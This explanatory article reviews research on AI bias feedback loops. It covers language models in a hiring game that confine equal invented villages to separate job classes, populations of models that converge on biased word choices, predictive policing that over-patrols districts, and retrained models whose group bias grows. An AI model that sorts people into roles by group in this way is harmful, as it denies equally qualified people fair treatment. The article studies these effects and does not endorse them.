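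Each run was one long conversation. In the introduction, the model was told it was a hiring consultant in a city of about 100,000 people, whose families came from four ancestral villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model would earn a point for every hire who turned out to be a perfect fit. As in the human version, there were forty vacancies and every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success.

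The whole record stayed in the conversation, so the model had access to every earlier hire. Its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, did not change. Any bias it formed during the game therefore depended on the transcript and ended with the conversation.

The introduction made sorting easy, with a warning that jobs "may require different kinds of skills" and a list of the twenty jobs in four rows, one for each class of job that the human study had identified. Nothing in the text suggested that the villages differed, but the only information the model had about each applicant was their village.

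Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt type, shuffling the job order each time. One type of prompt asked for an immediate answer, and the other asked the model to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). Two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to.

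### Measuring who gets which job

The main measure, the stratification index, shows how far each group is confined to one of the four classes of job. It uses entropy, as the human study did, but calculates it separately for each group. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires in the four classes, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

A group's entropy is 2 when its hires are spread evenly across the job classes and 0 when they all fall in one class. The index subtracts each group's entropy from 2 and averages the result over groups and runs, so 0 means no sorting and 2 means that each group is hired into only one class of job.

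Suppose ten Tufas get jobs, seven of them in the doctors' class and one in each of the others. Their entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × (0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36

and they score 2 − 1.36 = 0.64. Even a consultant who picked at random would score more than zero, because ten people rarely divide evenly among four classes. A split of 5, 2, 2 and 1 scores 0.24, which is close to the average of 0.25 for random assignment.

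A second measure, between-group divergence, compares the mix of jobs held by different groups. It is zero when two groups hold the same mix and highest when they have no class of job in common. The third, the group assignment stochasticity index (GASI), makes the same comparison between one group's jobs in two different runs. A high GASI means that the Tufas might be mostly doctors in one run and mostly janitors in the next.

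None of the three metrics measures how many people from each group get hired. A consultant who recommended Tufas for all forty vacancies would have a stratification index near zero, because Tufas would hold every kind of job, even though no one from the other groups would be hired.

### More sorting than people

Every frontier model (the most advanced one tested from each family) stratified jobs by group more than the roughly 200 human players did. The right-hand column below converts each score into the share of a group's hires that would fall in its main class of job if the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

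| Decision-maker | Stratification index | Approximate share in main class |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 | 78% |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct answer | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Scores varied widely between models. Qwen's was statistically indistinguishable from the human score, while o3 came close to assigning each village its own type of job.

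As in the human game, sorting the groups into different jobs didn't lower the score, since every way of filling the vacancies earns about 36 points out of 40. Wu and colleagues instructed the models to make successful hires but didn't mention distributing jobs evenly. When they later added a bonus for variety, most models spread the jobs far more evenly.

### Newer models and the BBQ benchmark

Within each of the six model families that Wu and colleagues compared, newer and larger models stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly, scored more than eight times as high as its predecessor Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku's score was therefore about 0.22 or lower, slightly below the score for random assignment. Haiku may have rotated through the villages or kept picking the same one, since either pattern gives a low index.

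Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. A weak model chooses more or less at random, whereas a strong one recommends a Reku as a dishwasher after a Reku did well as a cashier. This is plausible, but "precise" overstates it, because when nine hires in ten succeed, one success is very weak evidence about a village. The stronger models may simply be better at finding a pattern in the transcript and sticking to it.

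The trend is the opposite on BBQ, a widely used benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions about people. A typical item describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something discreditable, without giving enough information to tell. Newer models do better on BBQ, but when Wu and colleagues plotted BBQ scores against stratification, the models that looked fairer on the benchmark stratified the villages most.

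The comparison shows that a good BBQ score doesn't guarantee that a model will be fair over a series of decisions. BBQ's questions cover groups that already have stereotypes, and each question stands alone, so a model can't develop a new stereotype during the test. The comparison doesn't show that making a model fairer on BBQ causes it to stratify, because newer models are also more capable in general, which could explain both trends.

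The detailed scores come from models released up to 2025. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the study and repeats the finding that newer models stratify more. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports that o3 stratified the most of 15 models. If both articles are right, the trend has exceptions, because three models from the year after o3 sorted the groups less than it did. Neither article gives the newer models' scores. Both describe work by the original team, so neither is an independent replication.

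### Is it the game?

The result could depend on the Toma City story or on the points, so Wu and colleagues wrote two new versions without points. In one, the model placed refugees in Canadian cities grouped into four regions. The refugees came from the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa, four very small peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus about whom a model has probably learned few stereotypes. In the other, the model assigned conscripts from the four Toma City groups to numbered army camps in four divisions. Across five frontier models, the average index was 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts, lower than in the hiring game but still above the human score in that game.

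The researchers also ran the hiring game with ReAct, a common framework for letting a model act as an agent through software tools. The sorting persisted, with GPT-4o scoring 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.42.

These variations bear on another possible explanation, that the models' training data included descriptions of the experiment. This could easily have happened, since psychologists published the first Toma City game in 2022. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, give some reason to take this explanation seriously. In four studies of economic biases, they found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. They conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling for language models.

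Rote imitation can't explain everything, because a model that had only memorised Toma City would have little to copy when it placed Udi refugees in Saskatoon. A looser form of imitation is harder to rule out, since a model may have learned that people in such games end up matching groups to roles, and then reproduced that pattern.

### Does repeating success explain the sorting?

According to the bandit theory, models sort groups into jobs because they repeat choices that succeeded, so they should do this much less when success is rare. Wu and colleagues tested this by cutting the success rate from 90 to 10 per cent for every group and job. They left out the reasoning models because of the cost.

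Stratification generally fell, as the theory predicts, but only GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning first dropped below the random baseline. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. At a 10 per cent success rate, a run of forty hires contains about four successes, so Llama had few successes to repeat. Its direct answers still confined the villages to separate kinds of work, so something other than repeating successes must have caused the separation, perhaps a tendency to be consistent or a plan adopted at the start.

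Because real jobs differ in difficulty, the researchers also varied the success rate by job. They asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population could succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6 to 87 per cent, as the success rates. Within each job, every village still had the same success rate. GPT-4o had shown almost no sorting when the rate was 10 per cent for every job, but with varied rates its index rose to 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning.

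In the last test of this kind, the villages actually differed. Each had a 90 per cent success rate in its best class of job, 75 per cent in its worst, and 80 and 85 per cent in the other two. After forty hires, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at a job from each class. The models named the best group 26.3 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and the worst group 23.3 per cent of the time. Giving the models eighty rounds, and telling them so, made no significant difference.

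Most of the gap between the models' 26 per cent and a perfect score comes from how little evidence the test provided. Each class of job came up about ten times in forty rounds. A consultant who shared those vacancies evenly would see two or three results per village, far too few to tell 90 per cent from 85. Picking the village with the best record, and breaking ties at random, would identify the right one only about a third of the time, or just under 40 per cent of the time over eighty rounds. The models did worse than this, so they did waste some evidence. Wu and colleagues may be right that early feedback swayed the models so easily that they couldn't adapt their exploration.

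If a model filled jobs according to its answers to these questions, about 83 per cent of its hires would succeed, compared with 82.5 per cent if it chose at random and 90 per cent if it had perfect knowledge.

### New bias or inherited bias

Even an invented name like "Weki" might carry associations from a model's training data, or the model might favour whichever name comes first in a list. Wu and colleagues used a measure called GASI to check for these existing biases. An inherited association should push the groups into the same roles in every run, whereas a bias that develops from lucky and unlucky hires should produce different roles each time. GASI averaged 0.52 for the frontier models and 0.47 for people, which the researchers took as evidence that the models learned their biases during the game.

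GASI is hard to interpret by itself, because a decision-maker who barely sorts the groups will score low even if the roles are random. Between-group divergence gives a rough baseline. Suppose each run randomly reassigns the four roles among the villages. In any two runs, the Tufas then have a one-in-four chance of getting the same role both times. When their roles differ, the two sets of Tufa jobs should differ about as much as the jobs of two villages within a single run. GASI should therefore be at least three-quarters of the between-group divergence.

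| Decision-maker | Between-group divergence | Three-quarters of that | GASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Frontier models, average | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o with real ethnic groups, direct answer | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

People and DeepSeek-R1 pass this test, and so do the frontier models on average. But o3, which sorted villages most extremely, fails it. It gave villages the same roles from run to run more often than would happen by chance, so some of its bias was probably there at the start.

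Claude Sonnet 4 is a clearer exception. When it answered directly, it stratified almost as much as o3, but its GASI was only 0.30, about half of what random roles would give. Wu and colleagues also ran the game with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and with jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with those groups (last row of the table). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again stratified heavily, but their GASI ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, and the researchers concluded that the models were mostly reproducing existing associations. Claude's score with invented villages is at the top of that range, so Claude may also have been mostly reproducing existing associations.

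Wu and colleagues also checked the models' first choices. They offered each model a single vacancy with no history, repeated this 20 times for each of the 20 jobs, and calculated one stratification index from each model's 400 answers. The scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.234. Since random assignment scores 0.25 in the main game, they judged that no model had begun with a systematic association.

The 0.25 baseline is wrong for that comparison because it reflects chance variation in a small sample, about ten hires per village. Over 400 choices, chance mostly averages out, and random picking would score about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly, had the highest score at 0.234, more than ten times that. Qwen scored 0.190 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.142 under the same prompt, so they too seem to have started with some preference about which village suited which work.

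The best evidence for new bias comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its first choices were close to chance, scoring 0.036 and 0.037 under the two prompts. Yet its choices ended up more stratified than people's, with a GASI of 0.60 under both prompts, and it gave the villages different roles in different runs. Claude Sonnet 4 came much closer to this pattern when it reasoned first, with a first-choice score of 0.081 and a GASI of 0.61. The prompt can therefore change whether a model's bias is mostly inherited or mostly new.

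The published prompt names the villages in the same order every round, so a low GASI score could also come from a habit of pairing the first village named with the first row of jobs, without any association between Tufas and competence. A high score could come from a model that invented an arbitrary scheme in the opening rounds and followed it regardless of results, since this would produce different roles in each run, as learning from results would. Llama's behaviour at a 10 per cent success rate suggests that models follow such schemes at least sometimes.

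### Allocations without measured beliefs

Unlike the human players, the models never rated the groups' warmth and competence. Wu and colleagues' three measures all describe who got which job.

The closest measure of belief comes from the version with unequal villages, where the model was asked which group was most likely to succeed at a given job. This is a weak measure because the model had to name a group and couldn't express doubt or answer that the groups were alike. The groups in that version also weren't alike, so the answers can't show that a model came to see equal groups as different.

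A model could sort the villages without any belief about them. After hiring one Weki as a janitor, it might keep doing so because that is the easiest way to continue the pattern in the transcript. A model can also encode distinctions that its decisions don't show. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found equal hiring rates alongside unequal internal signals, and concluded that behaviour often understates the distinctions a model encodes. Hiring decisions are therefore an unreliable guide to how a model represents a group, and the hiring game needs a direct test of those representations. Researchers could ask the model for warmth and competence ratings, or look for the relevant internal signals before and after forty hires.

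This gap affects the study's largest claim. Wu and colleagues write in their discussion that allocational bias leads to representational distortions that "reinforce and legitimize" the disparities over time. The experiment establishes the first step, an unequal allocation among equals, but it didn't measure the distortion in the models or test legitimation. The researchers didn't ask a model to justify its hiring, show the result to an observer, or have a later system learn from it.

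### From forty rounds to an employer

In the refugee version of the game, most models relied less on ethnicity when they also knew the refugees' age and education, the kind of information recruiting software can get from a CV. Gemini and Claude still had an index of around 0.7.

Feedback is also slower in real hiring. Toma City's consultant finds out at once whether a hire worked out, but an employer may wait a year, and many recruiting tools never receive the result. A model that doesn't receive results can't form new biases from them, although it would still have its inherited biases. The danger is greater for a system that keeps long-term records of its own decisions and their outcomes.

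The experiment is also too short, at forty or eighty rounds, to show whether a language model would eventually notice that the villages are equal, or whether a longer transcript full of successful Weki janitors would make it more certain that they differ. Under Thompson sampling, beliefs can become accurate over a long run even while allocation stays lopsided. The experiment is good evidence that capable models can divide equal groups into unequal roles with very little encouragement, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in actual hiring.

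### Bias that appears between models

Every consultant in Toma City worked alone, but when several models interact, a bias can appear that none of them shows when tested individually. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) demonstrated this with the naming game, which researchers use to study how groups settle on conventions.

In one experiment, 24 copies of the same language model were repeatedly paired at random. Each member of a pair named a letter from a short list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five encounters but no information that it belonged to a larger group. With ten letters to choose from, the copies settled on a common letter for all four models tested, and within 15 rounds for three of them. Some letters became the common choice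 much more often than others, although any letter would have worked equally well.

In a version with two letters, Q and M, the preference emerged over repeated encounters. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is not statistically different from chance. It still showed no preference in the second encounter. By the third, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and each agreement on M made the next one more likely.

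Copies almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. They treated the two letters differently when their memories were mixed. After failing to match with M and then with Q, a copy went back to M in 85 per cent of cases. After failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q in only 45 per cent.

So the model had a bias that affected only how it responded to certain histories, and a test of its first choice couldn't have found it. Wu and colleagues' check on first choices has the same limitation, since a model might have no initial preference among the villages and still give up on Wekis after one failure while giving Tufas a second chance. GASI offers some protection, because such an unequal response would tend to produce the same roles in every run. In the naming game, the same letter did tend to win, so this bias was inherited in the sense used here, even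 though it appeared only through interaction.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with pairs of socially loaded words, such as "straight" and "gay" or "her" and "his". They tested four models on eleven word pairs. Because running thousands of copies of a model would have been too expensive, they recorded the probability of each word for each of the 1,365 memories a copy could have, then simulated the populations from those probabilities.

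Interaction could strengthen a preference that single copies already had, create one where they had none, or reverse one. A single copy of Llama favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. All four models had nearly identical starting tendencies for "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

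The words in the coordination game didn't refer to anyone. A population that agrees on "African" has only settled on a shared word. It hasn't denied anyone a job or formed an opinion of Africans. Flint and colleagues define bias as an imbalance within the coordination game. Their results show how interaction can change a preference, but testing whether a team of hiring models would develop a shared stereotype about Wekis would require an experiment that combines the two games.

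The bias grew stronger as the group got larger. When copies of GPT-4o had to agree on either "White" or "African", groups of three chose "African" in 60 per cent of runs, groups of ten in 72 per cent, groups of a hundred in 98 per cent, and groups of a thousand in every run. A developer who tested ten copies before releasing a thousand would have underestimated the bias.

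## Systems retrained on the results of their own decisions

The consultants in Toma City lost their records when the conversation ended. A real organisation keeps its records for years and may train its next model on them, so a lopsided pattern in one system's decisions can carry over into the system that replaces it.

Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, where software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur. Police send extra patrols to those places, officers record the crimes they find, and the new records go into the next forecast. The feedback is one-sided, as in hiring, because patrols find crime only where they go. But police also hear about crimes from victims and witnesses, including in places they don't patrol.

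### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest vendors of predictive policing software, on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey estimates drug use without relying on police data. They applied the survey's figures to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's make-up, and estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a map. The estimated rate of drug use varied little across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

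Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the three groups. This disparity is an inherited bias because it came from records that already existed. Feedback played no part, since the software never sent out any patrols.

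A simulation of predictive policing tested the effect of feedback. Each day, it added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded in every map square the algorithm had targeted, as if the extra officers had found more, and the algorithm used the enlarged record the next day. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for other squares grew larger than it did without the added crimes.

Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests, that it didn't forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. More importantly, the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. If patrols find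 extra crime wherever they go, even a record that starts out accurate will become unrepresentative.

That is right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the assumed figure of 20 per cent. The objection about crime reports is also stronger than the reply suggests, as a simpler model shows.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, but nobody records anything in the other district.

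If both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the officer is equally likely to go to either. If the first crime turns up in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of patrolling A next is two-thirds. A second crime in A raises it to three-quarters. A low crime rate slows the process, because most days add no ball, but it doesn't change the possible outcomes.

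In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a random value drawn from Beta(r, b), where r and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If there is one ball of each color at the start, every split is equally likely. The same mathematics describes Thompson sampling between two options that always succeed.

The longer the starting record, the less the final share depends on chance. If the urn starts with 10 red balls and 5 black, A's final share averages two-thirds, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If it starts with 100 and 50, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only 4 points. So when crime rates are equal, the loop on average preserves an old imbalance rather than worsening it, and more patrolling never reveals that the rates are equal.

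The result is different if the crime rates differ even slightly. Say the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which would give B 52 per cent. But they proved that B eventually gets all the patrols, whatever the starting record, because it gains balls slightly faster, which brings it more visits, and those visits add more balls.

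This is a result about the very long run, however. If both records start at 50 crimes, they grow roughly according to

n_B/50 = (n_A/50)^1.1

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls for each district and 1.1 is the ratio of the crime rates. The difference in crime rates alone would give B 60 per cent of the patrols only after the officer had found about 7,000 crimes, which would take some 180 years. For B to reach 90 per cent, the officer would have to find more than a trillion.

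With Oakland's figures the loop is much faster, because the districts differ more and a patrol finds several crimes a day. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two districts with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 incidents. They set the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, based on Lum and Isaac's estimates. Because PredPol trains only on recent data, they gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, but they found similar results without this. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the top district, although its fair share was 56.7 per cent. They also paired the top district with one that had only 7 recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 drug crimes a day. That district should have received 39 per cent of the patrols but ended up with almost none.

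Reports from residents change the picture considerably, because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer happens to be. If discovered and reported crimes count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, A's final share is

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ)

where s is A's true share of crime and κ is the sum of the two crime rates divided by the difference between them. For rates of 10 and 11 per cent, κ is 21 and B's share comes to about 54 per cent, close to the correct 52. For Oakland's top two districts, the leader gets 60 per cent instead of 57. In the urn, then, reports remove most of the runaway effect but never quite all of it. PredPol's own algorithm was less stable. When Ensign and colleagues simulated it with a large number of reports, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

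The rule for assigning patrols also matters. The urn model assigns them in proportion to recorded crime, but the policing simulation in *FairSense* (2025), a study of how fairness changes over time, sends extra officers to the 50 locations with the highest forecasts. Suppose a department with two districts always patrols the one with more recorded crime, and records only the crime its patrols find. The district that starts with more recorded crime gets every patrol and accounts for every new record, so it stays ahead even if its true crime rate is lower.

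### From a record of patrols to a belief about residents

Suppose an officer makes 900 visits to district A and 100 to district B, and finds a crime on one visit in ten in both. The record then shows 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the districts have equal populations, anyone who divides crimes by residents will conclude that people in A offend nine times as often as people in B. Dividing crimes by visits correctly gives equal rates, but a list of crimes doesn't include the number of visits.

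The hiring game doesn't have this problem, because an employer knows both how many Wekis it has hired and how many of them succeeded. The urn model records only the number of crimes found, so a longer record doesn't correct the error.

PredPol's founders described their system as race-neutral because its only inputs were the type, place and time of past crimes. In a segregated city, though, where people live often indicates their race. If most residents of neighborhood A are Black and most residents of neighborhood B are white, the 90 crimes recorded in A and the 10 in B seem to show a difference between Black and white people. Every entry in the record is true, since the officer did find those crimes. But HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) explains that the software learns how police record crime, which is different from learning about crime.

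Lum and Isaac, like Ensign and colleagues, show how a misleading record can arise. Neither team tested whether police officers or the public believe that record and draw the false conclusion about residents, and a simulation of patrols can't test that.

### Correcting the count

Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some crimes found in places where a patrol was likely anyway. When a patrol finds a crime, they draw a second ball and record the crime only if its colour differs from the first ball's. If 90 per cent of the balls are red, the colour for A, a crime found in A has a 10 per cent chance of entering the record and a crime found in B has a 90 per cent chance.

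With a crime rate of 10 per cent in both districts, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are

red: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

black: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

In each line, the numbers are the chance of a visit, the chance of finding a crime and the chance of keeping it. The two districts now add to the record at the same rate despite the unequal patrols, so the urn moves towards an even split. If B's crime rate were 11 per cent, its figure would be 0.0099, and the districts would add to the record in the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

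Survey statisticians use the same idea when they give less weight to people the survey was more likely to reach. The correction filters only the data that goes into the software, and crimes that residents report don't need this filter. In simulations with the Oakland figures, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right split, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

When patrols are split 90 to 10 between equal districts, the method discards data on 82 per cent of the crimes that officers find. It also requires the department to know how likely each patrol was, and to keep sending some patrols to every district, because no weighting can recover crimes in a district that nobody visits.

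The assumption most likely to fail is that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people in A for behaviour they would ignore in B, the correction adjusts for the number of visits but not for what officers do there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work in that case.

### Evidence from deployed systems

A deployed system's data can become contaminated. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, consistently predicted too many cases between 2011 and 2014. According to Lum and Isaac, many people blame Google's own search suggestions, which had begun to recommend flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. That case did not involve social groups, and evidence about groups is harder to find. The Markup (2021) pointed out in its investigation of PredPol that the Oakland study used none of the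 company's actual predictions, and that vendors had not made the raw data public.

The most direct field test comes from Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty 500-by-500-foot boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether an algorithm or a human crime analyst chose the boxes, and the officers didn't know which.

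The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two conditions, either across the divisions as a whole (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime in the algorithm's boxes were about the same as in the analysts' in two divisions and lower in the third.

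This is consistent with the urn model, which also predicts little runaway feedback under the conditions in Los Angeles. The algorithm there learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, and the extra arrests in its boxes did not feed into its forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be justified for a system that learns from arrests, or from offences where officers have more discretion.

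The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop. The algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps alternated within the same divisions, so if earlier patrols had distorted the crime records, both kinds of map would have been based on those records. If both sent officers to minority neighbourhoods too often, comparing them would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

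The original 2015 report on the trial also involved a conflict of interest. Brantingham and Mohler helped write it, and the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* states that several of the report's coauthors had a financial stake in PredPol.

Real patrols may also prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) used data from a large urban jurisdiction and found that police presence prompted by an algorithm reduced serious property crime. But a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute. Where patrols do deter crime, they have less of it to find, which counteracts the feedback loop.

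More detailed simulations also give mixed results. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared several forecasting methods in a simulated Baltimore. Bias between neighbourhoods kept rising in most scenarios, especially with PredPol and with a method that draws a smoothed map of recent crime, while bias between races kept rising in fewer. Where racial bias wasn't rising, the race that received the most police attention had changed by the end, and a longer run might have shown bias growing in the new direction. A feedback loop can therefore concentrate patrols on particular places without steadily doing so on one race.

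### When past prejudice makes a model more generous

One-sided records can even favour the group that suffered the prejudice. Suppose a set of Tufa and Weki applicants have identical CVs. In each group, half impress the hiring manager at interview, and they succeed in the job 80 per cent of the time. The other half succeed 40 per cent of the time. The data doesn't record the interviews. The manager is prejudiced and hires any Tufa but only the Wekis who impress. In the records, hired Wekis therefore succeed 80 per cent of the time and hired Tufa 60 per cent, so a system trained on those records would favour Wekis.

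The Tufa hires then succeed 60 per cent of the time and the Weki hires 80 per cent. A model trained on those results, with only each person's CV and group as inputs, will rate Wekis above Tufas, although the two groups are equally good.

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the more prejudiced the human decision-maker was against a group, the more the trained model favours that group. They call this bias reversal. For example, police officers who search Black pedestrians on weak suspicion find contraband less often, so a model trained on the results of those searches predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians than it would if the officers had been fair.

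The result requires that the data contain outcomes only for people who were selected, that the decision-maker held one group to a different standard, and that the decision-maker used relevant information that the data lacks. The outcome also has to be measured fairly, which it isn't if an officer plants evidence or a supervisor marks down good work. What the model learns to predict matters just as much:

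| What the model learns to predict | Whose records it trains on | Effect of past prejudice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Only people who were selected | Reversed | Predicting job performance from the results of past hires |
| The human decision | Everyone | Inherited | Predicting whom a recruiter would have hired |
| The outcome, counted as zero for anyone not selected | Everyone | Inherited | Treating a pedestrian whom nobody searched as carrying nothing |

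The urn resembles the last row because a district that nobody patrols adds no crimes to the record, as if none had happened there. Rambachan and Roth's result is therefore little reassurance about software that counts discovered crimes, even though their main example also comes from policing.

They checked the theory against records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which included more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They selectively removed searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias against Black pedestrians, then trained models without the officers' stated reasons for each stop. The results matched the predictions in all three rows of the table. This is still a simulation because the researchers created the differences in bias, although the searches were real.

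"Reversed" means that the model treats the group better than it would have if the earlier decisions had been unbiased, which is not necessarily fair. A model trained only on people who were selected tends to overestimate job performance or the chance of finding contraband. Prejudice in hiring makes the overestimate larger for the group concerned, because only its most impressive members got jobs, while prejudice in police searches makes it smaller, because officers also searched people who gave little cause for suspicion. If the model isn't given group membership, the effect can be in either direction. The theory also assumes plenty of data, whereas the firms in Komiyama and Noda's market made errors because they had so few minority hires to learn from.

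The advantage may not last, either. If the model in the example replaces the manager and hires Wekis on their CVs alone, 60 per cent of them will succeed, and a version trained on those results will give them a lower estimated success rate.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan et al., 2023) uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, to classify the loops in automated decision-making. It concludes that a loop can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias. So knowing that a system trains on its own results isn't enough to predict how its bias will change.

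### Models trained on the output of other models

A model that generates text or images can affect the training data of later models without making decisions about anyone. People publish its output on the web, and developers collect it along with other content. Earlier research found that when each model trains on the previous model's output, rare kinds of content disappear and quality falls, a process known as model collapse.

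In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) examined how such retraining affects social groups. They trained chains of image generators, with each generator learning from pictures made by the previous one. Alongside these, they trained chains of classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, with each classifier learning from labels assigned by the previous one.

With CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the minority group's share of the generated pictures eventually fell to zero. With FairFace, another set of faces, the pictures deteriorated but the balance between groups remained. With a set of handwritten digits, coloured to represent group membership, the pictures converged on a shape like an 8, as if all the digits were overlaid, and both colours remained common. Wyllie and colleagues concluded that it is hard to predict which group will dominate.

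They also found that the damage is easy to miss. Each classifier appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair when they tested it against labels from its predecessor, and only a comparison with the original data revealed the decline. A developer whose test data comes from the same contaminated source as the training data would therefore see no problem.

*Data Feedback Loops*, by Taori and Hashimoto, helps explain why bias grows in some chains of retrained models and not in others. Taori and Hashimoto found that the amount of amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs resemble random samples from its training data. Suppose 70 per cent of the nurses in a dataset are women. If 70 per cent of the nurses a model generates are also women, it passes the same proportion on to its successor. If the model always picks the more likely gender, all the nurses it generates are women, and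 the new data used to train its successor contains no male nurses.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) followed gender bias through generations of a language model in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training. In one version of the experiment, it completed biographies from their human-written openings, so roughly half of the text was synthetic. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

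The measure of bias is the gap between the model's accuracy for men and for women when it chooses between a person's real occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The table gives the typical gap (the root mean square) across occupations, in percentage points.

| Training text | Model between rounds | Start | Highest | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Training continues | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
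| Completed biographies | Training continues | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed biographies | Starts afresh | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies | Training continues | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Whole biographies | Starts afresh | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

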